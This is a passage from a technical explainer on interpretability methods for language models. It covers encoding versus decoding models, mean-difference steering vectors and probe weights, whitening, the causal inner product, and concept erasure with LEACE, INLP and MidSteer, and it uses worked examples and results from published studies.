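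The conclusions also depend on the order of events. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, and the researcher can assign it at random. In a response-based experiment, such as one that predicts which hand a person will move, the brain activity comes first.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
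|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unknown | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| No | Unknown | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Unknown | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possible cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps to decode it | Not a cause, but helps to decode it |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

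The rules assume that every statistical dependence shows up in the data and that no two causal influences cancel exactly. "Direct" means that no other measured channel lies in between.

A decoding model by itself cannot show which channels a stimulus affects. If the stimulus changes channel 1, which changes channel 2, then the stimulus affects both channels, but channel 2 adds nothing to a decoder that already has channel 1. In the heartbeat example, the decoder needs the distractor channel even though the stimulus has no effect on it. Similarly, an encoding model by itself cannot show which channels cause a response. If channel 1 causes a movement and also drives channel 2, both channels differ between movements, but changing channel 2 would not change the movement.

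Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings of 18 people told to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in several areas varied with the instruction. By combining the two kinds of model, they concluded that some areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, responded to the instruction only through other brain processes. They also point out that Haufe and colleagues' formula turns a linear decoder into an encoding model. A researcher with one fitted decoder can therefore use the combined rules if all the variables are jointly Gaussian.

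If a researcher assigns the concept to texts at random, a nonzero entry of Δμ is an effect of that change in the text. But steering depends on whether the activation causes the model's output, and a nonzero entry indicates only that it might. If the researcher merely collected the texts, we can't even conclude that the concept affected the activation, because a third factor, such as the topic, may influence both the label and the activation.

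### A case where the probe is closer to the concept

Suppose the concept raises coordinate 1 of the activation by one unit, and an unrelated feature raises coordinate 2 by one unit. The feature is present in 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones. Both coordinates also have independent noise with variance 0.1. The mean difference is then

Δμ = (1, 0.9 − 0.1) = (1, 0.8)

which is 39 degrees from the concept's direction, (1, 0).

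For the Fisher discriminant we need the variances within a class. Coordinate 1 has only its noise, 0.1. Coordinate 2 also varies because some examples in each class have the feature and others lack it, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and brings its variance to 0.19. The discriminant is

w = (1/0.1, 0.8/0.19) = (10, 4.2) ∝ (1, 0.42)

The decoder weight vector w is only 23 degrees from the concept direction. A step along Δμ that raises the concept by one unit also raises the other feature by 0.8, compared with 0.42 for a step along w that does the same. Converting w into an activation pattern would make the estimate worse here, because multiplying w by the covariance gives back Δμ.

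The probe has a smaller weight on coordinate 2 because much of that coordinate's association with the label disappears once coordinate 1 is known. If coordinate 1 measured the concept perfectly, the weight on coordinate 2 would be zero. With noise variances of 0.01, the weights are (1, 0.08), only 5 degrees from the concept direction. With more noise, coordinate 1 measures the concept less accurately, so the probe relies more on the correlated feature in coordinate 2.

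The table shows how the two directions change with the feature's frequency, with the noise variance back at 0.1.

| Feature in positives | Feature in negatives | Δμ | Angle of Δμ from concept | Angle of w from concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| 70% | 30% | (1, 0.4) | 22° | 7° |
| 90% | 10% | (1, 0.8) | 39° | 23° |
| 100% | 0% | (1, 1) | 45° | 45° |

In the last row, the feature and the concept always occur together, so no method can separate them using these examples. In the other cases of this two-coordinate model, the probe weights w are closer to the concept direction than Δμ only if coordinate 1 varies less within a class than coordinate 2. If the noise in coordinate 1 had variance 1 instead of 0.1, the weights in the 90% case would be proportional to (1, 4.2), which is 77 degrees from the concept direction.

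### Balanced and paired examples

When the feature is equally common in both classes, it contributes nothing to Δμ. A researcher with labels for the feature can get the same result from unbalanced data by computing the mean difference separately for examples with and without the feature, then averaging the two. In the worked example, both differences are (1, 0).

Researchers can balance a dataset only for features they have thought of. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as common contaminants of mean differences, and warns that a dataset balanced for known features can still have hidden imbalances. For example, an imbalance in how often the professor was right may have contributed to Bajwa and Poesio's erratic results for sycophancy.

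Pairs of nearly identical texts avoid the need for a list. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Anything the two texts share cancels in their difference. Δμ does not depend on which examples are paired, so pairs help only by making the classes match exactly. In the worked example, if the feature is equally common in both classes, coordinate 2 of the estimated Δμ has a standard error of 0.12 with 50 randomly drawn examples per class and 0.06 with 50 pairs that share the feature.

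Paired texts can still differ in more than the concept. If every positive text ends in "happy" and every negative one in "sad", Δμ at the last token also contains whatever else distinguishes those two words. Using several words for each side would reduce this problem.

An imbalance can also come from the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that must answer "entailment" or "contradiction" for a pair of sentences. When the models failed on contradictions, they almost always answered "entailment", so the mean difference between successes and failures largely captured the preference for one answer word over the other. A direction from principal component analysis had the same problem, which shows that the examples caused it, not the averaging. Suggested remedies include balancing successes and failures by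 answer and swapping the answer words in some of the examples.

### A mean difference that reduced refusals

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean difference that had the opposite of its intended effect. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to answer 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, which they wanted it to refuse. At the last token of the question, a logistic probe on the activations separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, and the mean difference had an AUROC close to 1. But adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

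One reason may be that the labels described the questions, not the model's responses. Because Gemma made up most of its answers about invented entities, Δμ mainly compares questions that lead to made-up answers with questions that lead to correct ones. A mean difference between refused and answered questions about invented entities would have estimated refusal more directly.

Galeone and colleagues think that their mean difference captured differences in prompt structure, since the tokens it promotes have no common meaning. The output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so Gemma seems to represent how well it knows an entity. But this doesn't show that the mean difference captured that information.

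Confounding alone can't easily explain the reversal. Gemma refused some questions about invented entities and hardly any about real ones, so a linear readout that controls refusal should have a higher average for invented entities. Adding Δμ should then raise that readout, as in Belrose's worst-case theorem. So the later layers probably responded nonlinearly. It may also matter that Galeone and colleagues computed the vector at the end of the question but added it while the model was writing its answer.

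They also measured the angle between the mean difference for detecting an invented entity and a direction for refusing to answer, which they built from the model's output matrix instead of from activations. Each token has a row in that matrix, and moving the activation along that row makes the token more likely. They averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". This refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the mean difference, close to what two random directions would give.

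They built a second detection direction, also from output rows, with words such as "Unfortunately" on one side and "Paris" on the other. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and similar directions in three other models had cosines of up to 0.20. Adding the second detection direction to Gemma's activations reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals of real questions.

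These cosines are weak evidence that detection and control generally use different directions. The refusal direction depends on a guess about the first word of a refusal, and it describes the final output step, not what earlier layers use. The choice of words also affects the 0.12, because both hand-picked directions have "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, but they have "It" on opposite sides. Galeone and colleagues equate their refusal direction with the one from Arditi and colleagues, who computed theirs as a mean difference of activations.

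A small cosine doesn't predict failure either. In a second task, Gemma had to produce JSON without the marks that set off code in a document. A direction made from two output rows removed the marks in every test, although it was nearly at right angles to the mean difference between activations with and without them. The cosine between the two directions was near chance both for a behaviour that was easy to steer and for one that was hard. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine can't be used to predict whether steering will work.

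### Agreement and separation as predictors

Two other measures partly predict how well mean-difference steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and views. Each training pair contained the same question twice, once with the answer that fits a behaviour and once with the other answer. Adding a mean difference computed from 250 pairs moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

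Steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way when either of two measures was higher. The first is agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, Δμ. The second is the separation of the two classes along Δμ, in standard deviations.

Low agreement means individual differences partly cancel in the average. If all the differences had the same length L, their average cosine with Δμ would be ‖Δμ‖/L. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as Δμ, so the average cosine would be about 0.5. In the hardest datasets, they were more than four times as long, so it would be below 0.25.

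Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. They measured separation by the ratio

‖Δμ‖² / (tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁)

where each trace adds up the variances of all entries within one class. Its correlation with steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and was still 0.74 after they removed average differences between datasets. Agreement did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

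Part of this relationship may reflect the size of the added vector. Both studies added multiples of the unscaled Δμ, so a longer Δμ meant a larger added vector at the same multiplier. A longer Δμ also raises the ratio. This is less of a problem for Braun's count of answers that moved the wrong way, because changing the length of a small added vector changes the size of its effect but not its sign.

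To find out why separation predicts steering success, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known concept direction. Each activation combined a few randomly chosen other features with some amount of the concept, which differed between the classes. The separation ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between Δμ and the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to the overlap between the features' directions. They conclude that separation predicts steering success because it indicates how well Δμ recovers the concept.

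The artificial features, however, had the same distribution in both classes, so they affected Δμ only through sampling noise, which would average out with enough examples. A confounded feature instead raises the ratio. In the worked example above, the ratio is 1.1 when the second feature is equally common in both classes, 2.8 when its frequencies are 90% and 10%, and 5.0 when they are 100% and 0%. Over the same range, the angle between Δμ and the concept grows from 0 to 45 degrees. High separation can therefore mean that the examples differ in many ways.

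Agreement has the same weakness, and Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats suggests that this matters in practice. Some formats placed an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question. With these formats, the individual differences agreed much better, and for most datasets ten pairs were enough to get a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. But these vectors did not steer better. A plausible explanation is that all the differences also contained the effect of the instruction, which raises agreement without improving the estimate of the behaviour. However, the test questions used the original format, which may have put vectors from the other formats at a disadvantage.

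Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt formats, but a dataset that was easy to steer with one format was usually easy to steer with the others. Braun infers that success depends mainly on how the model represents a behaviour and that better prompts can't fix an unreliable vector. But all the formats used the same questions, so a flaw in those questions could also have affected every vector.

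### How probe coefficients depart from intervention effects

Agreement and separation both describe natural activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that no such measure can determine the effect of every intervention. Let F(h) be a model's output, and consider a second model with the output

F(h) + ζᵀ(h − h₁)

where h₁ is one natural activation and ζ is orthogonal to all differences between natural activations. The extra term is zero for every natural activation, so the two models behave identically until someone intervenes. If an experimenter adds a vector u, the changes in their outputs differ by ζᵀu. This can be any number, unless u is a combination of differences between natural activations.

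The mean difference is such a combination, so this proof doesn't apply to steering along it. The proof does apply to many directions from other sources, including those Guo and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. For each unit-length direction d, they fitted a probe that predicts the model's output from the score dᵀh. They then compared the probe's coefficient with the effect of a small step along d.

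For steering, the difference between the coefficient and the effect has exactly two parts. One is an omitted-variable term,

gᵀ(a − d)

where g is the average gradient of the output and a is the activation pattern of the score, scaled so that adding a or d raises the score by the same amount. The probe's coefficient reflects everything that naturally changes along with the score, but the experimenter changes only d. The other part comes from curvature. It compares the output's slope across natural examples with its average local gradient, and it is zero if the output is linear.

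Their simplest example has two coordinates that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a coefficient of 1, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. The pattern is (1, 1) and the step is (1, 0), so the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole error. Adding the pattern would change the output by 1, as the probe predicts. The mean difference works here because it includes every correlated feature, and one of them is the one that determines the output. The same property caused the error in the earlier example, where the researcher wanted to change only one of two correlated features.

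Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. The median effect of a small step was 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the probe's coefficient. The part of the error due to omitted variables had a median of 41% to 59% of the coefficient, and the part due to curvature had a median of 58% to 92%. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary probes, because each probe in the study read a single score at one token and so omitted far more than a probe that reads the whole activation.

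Gradients predicted the effects of small steps almost perfectly. A researcher can therefore compute gᵀΔμ, with one backward pass per prompt, to check whether a small step along the mean difference will move the output in the intended direction. Large steps still need a direct test, because when Guo and colleagues increased the steps to five times the highest natural value of each score, most effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted size.

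## What does whitening do, and how does LEACE use both directions?

A probe's weights and the mean difference, Δμ, point in different directions because activations vary more along some directions than others. Whitening changes the coordinates to even out this variation. The two directions coincide in whitened coordinates but differ again when converted back to the original ones. The erasure method LEACE uses both: it measures the concept with the probe's weights (the filter) and moves the activation along Δμ (the pattern).

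### One direction in whitened coordinates

Let S be the square root of the within-class covariance, meaning the symmetric matrix with positive variances for which SS = Σ_W. Whitening replaces each activation h with

h̃ = S⁻¹h

The within-class covariance of the new activations is S⁻¹Σ_W S⁻¹ = I, so they vary equally in every direction. The mean difference becomes

u = S⁻¹Δμ

The Fisher discriminant is the inverse covariance times the mean difference. The covariance is now the identity matrix, so the discriminant is also u.

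How we convert u back to the original coordinates depends on its role. As a readout it gives the score uᵀh̃ = uᵀS⁻¹h, so its weights on the original activation are

S⁻¹u = S⁻¹S⁻¹Δμ = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

which is the filter. As a displacement, adding u to h̃ is the same as adding Su to h, and

Su = SS⁻¹Δμ = Δμ

which is the pattern.

In the two-channel example, where Δμ is (3, 0) and the filter is (1, 2), S has rows (0.98, −0.23) and (−0.23, 0.31), and u is (3.71, 2.77). The length of u, 4.63, is the separation between the classes in standard deviations. Converting u to the original coordinates as a readout gives (7.14, 14.29), which has the same direction as the filter. Converting it as a displacement gives (3, 0), which is Δμ. The filter and the pattern are 63 degrees apart in the original coordinates but parallel in the whitened ones.

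The two converted vectors differ by a factor of the covariance, since Su = Σ_W(S⁻¹u). This is Haufe and colleagues' formula for turning a filter into a pattern. Whitening with the total covariance Σ_h instead changes S and the length of u but gives the same two directions.

Whitening thus provides the measure of length and angle that the conversion requires. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers routinely compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine. That comparison also depends on a measure of angle, usually the default one for the stored coordinates.

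Errors in the estimated covariance affect the two conversions differently. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001, whitening multiplies activations along it by 100. Converting a readout back multiplies by 100 again, so a small error in Δμ along that direction becomes 10,000 times as large in the filter. Converting a displacement back instead divides by 100, which gives Δμ regardless of the covariance used.

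### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, whiten with the covariance of a model's output vectors (also called unembedding vectors) instead of the covariance of its activations. Each word y in the vocabulary has an output vector g_y, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(g_yᵀh), where h is the activation after the last layer.

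"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats a concept as something that can change on its own, such as male to female, and specifies it with word pairs such as "king" and "queen". If the differences between the output vectors of such pairs all share a direction ḡ, then the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to ḡᵀh, so ḡ is a readout. Unlike a fitted probe, ḡ doesn't pick up correlations in a dataset. For instance, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect maleness, but the ḡ for French would not.

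The matching displacement v should change the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of the French "roi" against "king". So v must have a positive product with ḡ and a zero product with the readout of every concept that can vary independently of this one. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. One could estimate v from pairs of contexts that differ only in the concept, but such pairs are hard to find.

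They therefore look for a matrix M that turns ḡ into v. Training doesn't determine one, because replacing every g with Ag and every h with A⁻ᵀh leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged. They require that causally separable concepts be orthogonal under M, so that ḡ_WᵀMḡ_Z = 0 for separable concepts W and Z. An inner product with this property is a causal inner product, and Mḡ then has the properties that v needs. Under further assumptions they arrive at M = Σ_g⁻¹, where Σ_g is the covariance of the output vectors with every word in the vocabulary counted once. The two ways of turning a readout into a displacement are then

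activation covariance: a = Σ_h w

causal inner product: v = Σ_g⁻¹ḡ

Both results transform like displacements when the coordinates change. But the result from the activation covariance depends on the texts that produced the activations, while the result from the causal inner product depends only on the model's output matrix. The two have the same direction for every readout only if Σ_h is proportional to Σ_g⁻¹. If the two-channel example were the last layer of a language model and Σ_g were the identity matrix, the causal inner product would turn the readout (1, 2) into the displacement (1, 2), while the activation covariance would turn it into (1, 0).

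The formula M = Σ_g⁻¹ assumes that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions and that their readouts form a basis of the space. It also assumes that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that knowing a word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The words must come from the vocabulary because such correlations are common in running text. Even under these assumptions, orthogonality leaves d numbers in M undetermined, one for each dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. The choice affects only the length of v for concepts in the basis, but it can also change its direction for concepts that mix several of them.

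Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that orthogonality under this product is weak evidence about how a model represents concepts. They used different word lists to repeat experiments from a later paper that uses the same product. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although the two are opposites. Lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also gave nearly orthogonal directions, and so did output vectors from an untrained model. Whitening pushes vectors towards orthogonality, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. They also point out that the method covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which leaves out truthfulness and sycophancy.

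This criticism doesn't show that Σ_g⁻¹ gives poor displacements, which steering experiments would have to test, or that the stored coordinates are better. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* reports that ordinary angles sometimes reflect meaning reasonably well, even though the training objective doesn't determine them. It attributes this to gradient descent favouring solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal.

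### When no linear probe can read a concept

Erasure uses the covariance of the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the score.
- The two classes have the same mean activation.
- No entry of the activation covaries with the label.

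The first two conditions are equivalent by the same steps as in the proof of EleutherAI's worst-case steering theorem. The last two are equivalent because the covariance with the label is π(1 − π)Δμ, where π is the share of examples with the concept.

The theorem is about loss, and it doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls to chance. Suppose an activation has a single entry. When the concept is present, the entry is 1 in two thirds of cases and −2 in the rest. When the concept is absent, the entry is −1 in two thirds of cases and 2 in the rest. The entry averages zero in both classes, so logistic regression gives it a weight of zero. But a classifier that guesses "present" whenever the entry is positive is right 67% of the time.

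Suppose now that we want to erase a concept with a linear map, h → Ph, and have subtracted the overall mean from h. The map turns the mean difference into PΔμ, so it erases the concept exactly when

PΔμ = 0

Many maps satisfy this. For any readout q with qᵀΔμ ≠ 0, one of them is

h → h − Δμ(qᵀh)/(qᵀΔμ)

The subtracted vector has to be a multiple of Δμ, but almost any readout can determine how much of it to subtract.

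### The least change that erases a concept

Belrose and colleagues choose the map with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For two classes, we can derive it one entry at a time. Suppose the map subtracts q_iᵀh from entry i. To make the class means equal in that entry, the subtracted amount must differ between the classes by as much as the entry does:

q_iᵀΔμ = Δμ_i

The mean squared change to the entry is the variance of the subtracted amount, q_iᵀΣ_h q_i. We therefore need the readout with the least variance for a given gap between the classes, which is Fisher's problem again. The solution is a multiple of w = Σ_h⁻¹Δμ, and the condition fixes the multiple:

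q_i = Δμ_i w/(wᵀΔμ)

Every entry uses the same filter, and only the factor Δμ_i differs. Putting the entries together gives the two-class form of LEACE:

h → h − Δμ(wᵀh)/(wᵀΔμ)

The quotient (wᵀh)/(wᵀΔμ) estimates the centred label. It averages 1 − π over examples with the concept and −π over the others, the same values the centred label takes. LEACE computes this estimate with the filter w and subtracts that multiple of the pattern Δμ from h.

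Whitening with the total covariance, projecting and converting back gives the same map. Here S is now the square root of Σ_h. Removing the component along u = S⁻¹Δμ from a whitened activation subtracts u(uᵀh̃)/(uᵀu). Converting back turns the u outside the brackets, which is a displacement, into Δμ and the u inside, which is a readout, into w. A perpendicular projection in whitened coordinates is therefore slanted (oblique) in the original ones. With more than two classes, LEACE removes all the whitened mean differences at once.

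The best step for steering depended on how one measured the size of a change, but the best map for LEACE does not. Each entry has its own minimum, so weighting some entries more than others doesn't change which map is best, and this argument holds in any coordinates. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map is best for every measure of the form √(δᵀMδ).

An error in the estimated covariance Σ_h doesn't prevent erasure either. Any readout q with qᵀΔμ ≠ 0 makes the class means equal, so the only effect of the error is a larger change to the activations than necessary. An error in Δμ is more serious because it leaves some of the true mean difference in place.

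### Erasure in the two-channel example

With w = (1, 2) and Δμ = (3, 0), wᵀΔμ is 3, and LEACE subtracts (3, 0) × (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 from the activation. Channel 2 stays the same, and channel 1 becomes

h₁ − (h₁ + 2h₂) = −2h₂

This is the best linear prediction of channel 1 from channel 2. LEACE therefore keeps the part of channel 1 that channel 2 can reproduce, which contains no information about the concept.

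The table compares this with two perpendicular projections. The last column gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier on the result when the classes are equally common.

| Operation | Result | Mean squared change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (h₁, h₂) | 0 | 99% |
| Project out the weights | (0.8h₁ − 0.4h₂, −0.4h₁ + 0.2h₂) | 0.53 | 90% |
| Project out Δμ | (0, h₂) | 3.27 | 50% |
| LEACE | (−2h₂, h₂) | 2.67 | 50% |

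Projecting out Δμ, which here means setting channel 1 to zero, erases the concept but changes the activations by 3.27, the full variance of channel 1. LEACE changes them by 0.60 less, which is the variance of −2h₂. Projecting out the probe's weights changes the activations least but doesn't erase the concept. The fitted probe no longer works because its score is always zero, but a new probe along (2, −1) still classifies 90% of examples correctly.

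### Why removing probe weights takes many rounds

Projecting out a weight vector w that lies at angle θ to Δμ leaves a mean difference of length

‖Δμ‖ sin θ

Projecting out the weight vector w leaves 89% of the length of the mean difference Δμ in the two-channel example. It would leave about 95% for the reasoning probes in Llama, whose weights had a median cosine of 0.30 with the activation pattern. A single projection removes all of the mean difference only if w is parallel to Δμ, as it is in the limit of a very large ridge penalty.

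Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the procedure. It fits a probe, projects out its weights, and fits a new probe to what remains, until no probe does better than chance. In the two-channel example, the second round removes (2, −1), the only direction left, and the activations become (0, 0). This removes the concept, but it also removes everything in channel 2, which originally had no information about the concept.

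Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE by using each to erase the part of speech of each word in BERT, an older language model with 768 entries per activation. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of part-of-speech categories.

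Belrose and colleagues also tested how much the choice of readout matters when the displacement is right. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) projects out the mean differences perpendicularly, so for two classes it uses Δμ as both the readout and the displacement. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. They fitted the erasures layer by layer, each on activations that the earlier erasures had changed, because otherwise the concept could have reappeared. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte. In the random condition, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

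| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

SAL left the LLaMA models worse at prediction than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which has an error of 2.90. Both methods remove all the linear information about parts of speech, so SAL's extra error must come from damage to other information. The missing filter may not explain all of it, since SAL also doesn't subtract the average activation first.

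Unlike a perpendicular projection, LEACE can make an activation longer. In the two-channel example, it turns (0, 1) into (−2, 1), more than doubling its length. At some layers of some models, repeated erasure made activations grow until the computation failed. When LEACE would increase the total variance, Belrose and colleagues mix it with the perpendicular projection just enough to prevent the increase. The mixture still erases the concept because both maps send Δμ to zero.

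### Erasure with known labels

LEACE needs the filter because it has to work on activations without labels. If the label y of every activation is available, no estimate is necessary. In a blog post on this case, EleutherAI shows that the smallest change that makes the class means equal is

h → h − (y − π)Δμ

With equally common classes, this subtracts half of Δμ from every example with the concept and adds half of it to every other example, so the edit depends only on the pattern and not on the filter. In the two-channel example, the mean squared change is 9/4 = 2.25, compared with 2.67 for LEACE. The difference of 0.42 arises because LEACE estimates the label, and it equals the variance of the filter's output within a class.

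EleutherAI warns that this version can make a concept easier to read with a nonlinear probe. Suppose an entry is always 0 or 1, and the concept raises the probability of 1 from 40% to 60%. The mean difference is 0.2, so the method subtracts 0.1 from examples with the concept and adds 0.1 to the others. The possible values become −0.1 and 0.9 with the concept, and 0.1 and 1.1 without it. Both classes now average 0.5, but they share no values, so the label can be determined from this entry alone. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on such data often learned the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't add information this way, because it changes each activation without using its label.

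### From erasing a concept to switching it

Some steering methods scale their push to the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, study the rule

h → h − β(sᵀh)s

where s is the mean difference scaled to length one. At β = 1 the rule removes the component along s, and at β = 2 it reverses it, which should replace the concept with its absence.

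Gaintseva and colleagues prove that removing the component along Δμ is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. In the two-class case, this is because the filter w = Σ_h⁻¹Δμ then equals the pattern Δμ. They call such activations standardised, but dividing each entry by its standard deviation isn't enough, because the entries can still be correlated. For centred activations in general, the two operations agree only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_h, which makes the filter and pattern parallel. The large angles between weights and patterns in language models suggest that this condition can be far from met.

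Doubling the change in LEACE gives a method for switching a concept, which they call LEACE-Switch:

h → h − 2Δμ(wᵀh)/(wᵀΔμ)

In the two-channel example, LEACE-Switch turns channel 1 into −h₁ − 4h₂, whereas the simple reversal turns it into −h₁. Both swap the class means, but the reversal also flips the covariance between the channels within a class from −0.30 to +0.30, so the new activations vary in a way that natural ones don't. LEACE-Switch leaves the covariance at −0.30 and the variance of channel 1 at 1.02. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, as they are here, the switched activations have exactly the same distribution as natural ones.

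A switch works in both directions, which is not always desirable. Someone who wants a model to write about motorcycles instead of horses probably doesn't want it to replace motorcycles with horses. MidSteer, the method that gives the paper its name, therefore moves one concept to another without the reverse. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the activation with the labels for the source and the target concept, and w₁ = Σ_h⁻¹c₁. The method is

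h → h + (c₂ − c₁)(w₁ᵀh)/(w₁ᵀc₁)

Here, too, a filter determines the amount and patterns determine the direction. If c₂ is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance from 50,000 general prompts, which took less than half an hour for a 14-billion-parameter model. They first tested the three methods on SDXL, a model that generates images. All three turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. The simple reversal and LEACE-Switch also turned motorcycles into horses, while MidSteer left motorcycles almost unchanged. LEACE-Switch changed the images less than the simple reversal did for prompts about cows, pigs and dogs, but slightly more for prompts about legislators.

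They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows results at β = 5. Toxicity is an automatic score for responses to provoking prompts, and the last column gives a 0-to-10 rating of how well the model still expressed four unrelated concepts.

| Method | Toxicity | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 8.46 |
| Simple rule | 0.380 | 3.11 |
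| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 |

The simple rule and LEACE-Switch both move activations along a mean difference. They differ mainly in the readout and in whether they subtract the average activation before applying it, so the table suggests that reading with the filter prevents much of the damage. However, the table doesn't compare the two methods at equal side effects. At β = 3, the simple rule did almost no damage to the unrelated concepts (8.45), but it also hardly reduced toxicity (0.369).

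### What erasure leaves behind

Making the class means equal removes only the information that a linear probe can use. For example, if one class varies more than the other along some direction, the square of the coordinate still carries information about the label. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much information survives in the middle-layer activations of 13 language models for three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). After LEACE, a small neural network could still recover the concept with an accuracy that averaged 18 to 19 percentage points above always guessing the more common class, across the 39 combinations of model and concept. Its accuracy was at chance in only five combinations. After INLP, the margin was about 14 points.

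When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the classes' covariances differed most, about half of the surviving information disappeared, and the margin fell to about 9 points. Their method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation to lower the probe's performance, but only in directions in which nearby natural activations vary. Combined with the two earlier steps, it brought the average margin to zero. Accuracy on a second concept that they wanted to preserve fell by at most 3 points in 37 of the 39 cases. A version without the restriction to natural directions left a margin of about 10 points and stayed within that 3-point limit in only 30 cases. A margin of zero shows only that this kind of probe failed, and another kind might succeed.

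To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers erase the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the later layers may still be using nonlinear information about the concept that the erasure left behind, since those layers are nonlinear.

A change in behaviour is not conclusive either, because Δμ includes every feature that differs between the classes. In the earlier example, an unrelated feature made the mean difference (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). LEACE makes the class means equal in both coordinates, so a model that reads only the second coordinate would behave differently afterwards, even though it never uses the concept.

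Belrose and colleagues conclude from the prediction errors that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. Their random control makes it unlikely that removing a few arbitrary dimensions would do as much harm, but it doesn't match the size of the change to the activations. In LLaMA 7B, fewer than 20 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain less than half a percent of the variance on average, and the directions that distinguish parts of speech may contain far more.

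The erasure method can also change which layer appears to matter most. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time with INLP harmed the model's predictions most at layer 6. With LEACE, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Linear probes predicted parts of speech best at earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result more because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so the harm at layer 6 could have come from losing almost any information in them.
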